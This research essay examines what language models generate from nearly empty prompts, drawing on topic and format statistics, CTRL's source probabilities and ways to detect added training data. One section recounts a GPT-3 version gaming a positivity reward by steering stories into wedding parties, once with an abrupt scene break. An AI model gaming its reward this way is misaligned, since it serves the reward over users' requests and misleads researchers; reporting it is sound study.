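The largest study of nearly unprompted text is *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026). Kwon and Zou wrote 36 short openings with no particular subject, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down.", along with some that were only punctuation. They gave these to 16 models from four families without a chat template, sampling at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, and collected 256,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens. They then removed repetition loops and had a language model label each text by subject.

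| Model family | Programming and mathematics together | Religion | What stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 51.7% | under 0.05% | advanced material, such as competition-level algorithms |
| Qwen | 22.7% | 2.6% | a large cluster of multiple-choice exam questions |
| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 4.6% | religious writing that cites the Bible |
| Llama | the lowest of the four | 1.9% | literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%) |

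Kwon and Zou suggest that Qwen generates exam questions because its training made extensive use of them. That is plausible, but most of the 16 models were post-trained, so the questions could have come from either pretraining or post-training. G. and Lindsey also found that much of the topic of a post-trained model's text is determined before the first token, so these models' outputs may not show what their base models would generate.

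The phrases also affected the topics. Openings such as "This article presents," led more often to medicine and biology, while conversational phrases and bare punctuation led more often to mathematics and programming. Together AI, where Kwon works, emphasises in its blog post on the study, *What LLMs Think*, that the same patterns kept reappearing however the researchers varied the prompts. That is a fair description of the results when they split the phrases at random within each style, but the mix of topics clearly changed between styles.

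A model can handle a subject well even if few of these samples are about it. Fewer than 0.2% of GPT-OSS's texts were about law, but Kwon and Zou note that the model does not necessarily do worse than the others on legal benchmarks. Similarly, a model that almost never begins a short story unprompted may continue one very well.

The main difficulty in using these labels to study genre shifts is that they describe subjects rather than document types. A text labelled "literature" might be a novel, an essay about a novel or a set of exam questions on one. Qwen's multiple-choice questions are an exception, because their layout shows what kind of document they are.

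### The wedding party

Post-training can also create a genre preference that was never in the training documents. Astral Codex Ten relays an anecdote from Janus about a version of GPT-3 that steered everything towards wedding parties. OpenAI had rewarded it for writing text that a program rated as highly positive. Sometimes the story led naturally from the prompt to a wedding, but once the model just inserted a row of asterisks and started a new chapter at a wedding party.

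The wedding endings in these texts come from the reward. Somebody who counted them without knowing this might wrongly conclude that weddings dominated the model's training data, or that the model had inferred from each story that a wedding was coming. The asterisks would make the mistake easier, because the break looks like any other change of scene.

The same essay describes a subtler effect. Asked for a random number, an older version of GPT-3 gave varied answers, while a newer one trained on human feedback gave 63 a 36% probability. Both used the same temperature, so the difference was in the probabilities themselves. To test for such effects, a researcher could give the same openings to the base and rewarded versions of a model. If only the rewarded version turned stories into weddings, the reward would be the likely cause.

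### A reference distribution for web formats

To test whether unprompted texts match the training data, we need to know how many documents of each type the data contains. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) provide most of this information in *Organize the Web*. They sorted a 200-billion-token collection of web pages into 24 topics, such as health and religion, and separately into 24 formats, such as personal blog, news article and comment section. They trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels that a large language model gave to a sample of pages. Where the large model was confident, the classifier chose the same format 91.8% of the time.

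Topic and format were almost unrelated, scoring about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means that one gives no information about the other and 1 means that one determines the other. Kwon and Zou's topic labels therefore probably reveal little about format. Maps that group texts by similarity of meaning may not help either, because when Wettig and colleagues grouped web pages this way, the clusters matched topic much more closely than format.

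They also measured how two popular quality filters change the mixture. These are some of the shares, by tokens:

| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
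| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

FineWeb-Edu's filter selects pages that look educational, while DCLM's selects text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. Creative writing's share of the selected text is about four times as large with the DCLM filter as with FineWeb-Edu's. Two base models trained on the same crawl, filtered differently, could therefore have very different priors.

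These figures are shares of tokens, so a researcher would have to convert them to shares of documents before comparing them with unprompted texts. This means dividing each format's share by its average document length, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Before filtering, comment sections have 4.4 times as many tokens as creative writing. If the average comment section had 1,000 tokens and the average piece of creative writing 3,000 (invented figures), comment sections would outnumber creative writing by about 13 to 1. The researcher could then label a base model's unprompted texts with the version of the classifier that doesn't need a web address.

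The taxonomy has gaps that matter for genre shifts. It has no category for exam papers, and it labels each page only by its most prominent format, so a story with forty comments underneath counts as either creative writing or a comment section. The shares measure how common each format is, but not how often one follows another.

### Computing the most likely source

An older model made the prior explicit. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on sequences that each began with a code for the source, such as Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg or a particular Reddit forum. Since the model could say how probable a text was under each code, Bayes' rule gave the probability of each source:

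P(source | text) ∝ P(text | source) × P(source)

Keskar and colleagues had to supply the last factor themselves, because CTRL always started from a code and so learned no prior over sources. They first tried the proportions in the training data, but found that these favoured the largest sources too heavily, so they gave every source the same prior. With this equal prior, a legal-advice forum ranked as the most likely source of "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent." and Project Gutenberg as the most likely source of the opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet.

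The training proportions here would have been close to shares of tokens, because Keskar and colleagues cut their text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the code in front of each one. A book of 100,000 tokens would supply about 390 of the shorter sequences, while a brief forum post would supply only one.

The effect of the prior also depends on the length of the text. If one source has 1,000 times as much data as another, but each token of a text is 10% more probable under the smaller source, the smaller source becomes as probable as the larger one after about 73 tokens. Most of the queries were single sentences, which are too short for that. Small details also matter at this length. Removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." changed the top source from a forum for unpopular opinions to one for simple explanations.

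After 4,000 tokens of a story, the prior matters only for distinguishing document types that would have looked the same so far, such as a short story and an exam paper that begins with one. The share of exam papers among documents that begin with a story then matters much more than their share among all documents. Texts generated from an empty prompt mostly measure the share among all documents.

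### Exam questions and chat transcripts in recent training data

This difference is important because developers now add training data that is rare on ordinary web pages. *The Unconditioned Distribution of Current Open LLMs* looked for signs of such data in the single most likely text that each model produced from an empty prompt. The base version of Llama 3 8B produced a multiple-choice arithmetic question with its answer, and the post concludes that Meta probably used a lot of exam-like or instruction data. OLMo 1.7, whose developers had said that they used instruction data late in training, produced a programming question in the style of a help forum. Mistral's base model produced a list of the ten best things to do in Tulsa.

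The method is fallible, according to the post. JetMoE's developers described a similar late stage of training, but that model's most likely text was ordinary C code. A single most likely text also shows which opening is most predictable, and that opening need not come from the most common kind of document.

Adding training data can change what stories turn into without visibly changing a sample of unprompted texts. Suppose that a training set has a billion documents, of which a million begin with a story and 1,000 of those go on to exam questions. A model that matched this training set would turn 0.1% of its stories into exam questions. The developer then adds 50,000 synthetic reading exercises, each a story followed by questions. This raises the share of stories followed by questions to 51,000 of 1,050,000, or 4.9%, which is almost 50 times as high. But the exercises are only 0.005% of all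 documents, so a set of 10,000 unprompted texts would have only about a 39% chance of containing one or more of them.

Base models show hints of this. When Barmina and colleagues used everyday sentences as prompts, the longest passages the models reproduced from their training data included Bible verses and reading-comprehension texts. Fewer than 1% of the continuations contained a long passage of this kind, and they did not report how many of the rest turned into exercises without copying one.

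Chat transcripts could produce a frame shift in the same way. If the training data contains conversations in which an assistant writes a story and then offers to revise it, a base model may end a story with such an offer, switching from the author's voice to an assistant's. One of the loops that Kwon and Zou collected from a DeepSeek model repeated a conversation in which a mathematics question was labelled as from a human and the solution as from "gpt". They could not tell whether the model had memorised a real transcript or generated a new one in a familiar format.

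A developer who saves copies of a model during training could measure the effect of material added to the training data. The copies from before and after the addition would each continue the same 1,000 story openings at temperature 1, and readers would count how many turned into exam questions or chat. Each copy could also write 1,000 texts from an empty prompt. If the stories changed and the unprompted texts did not, the added material would have altered how the model continues stories while barely affecting how it begins documents.
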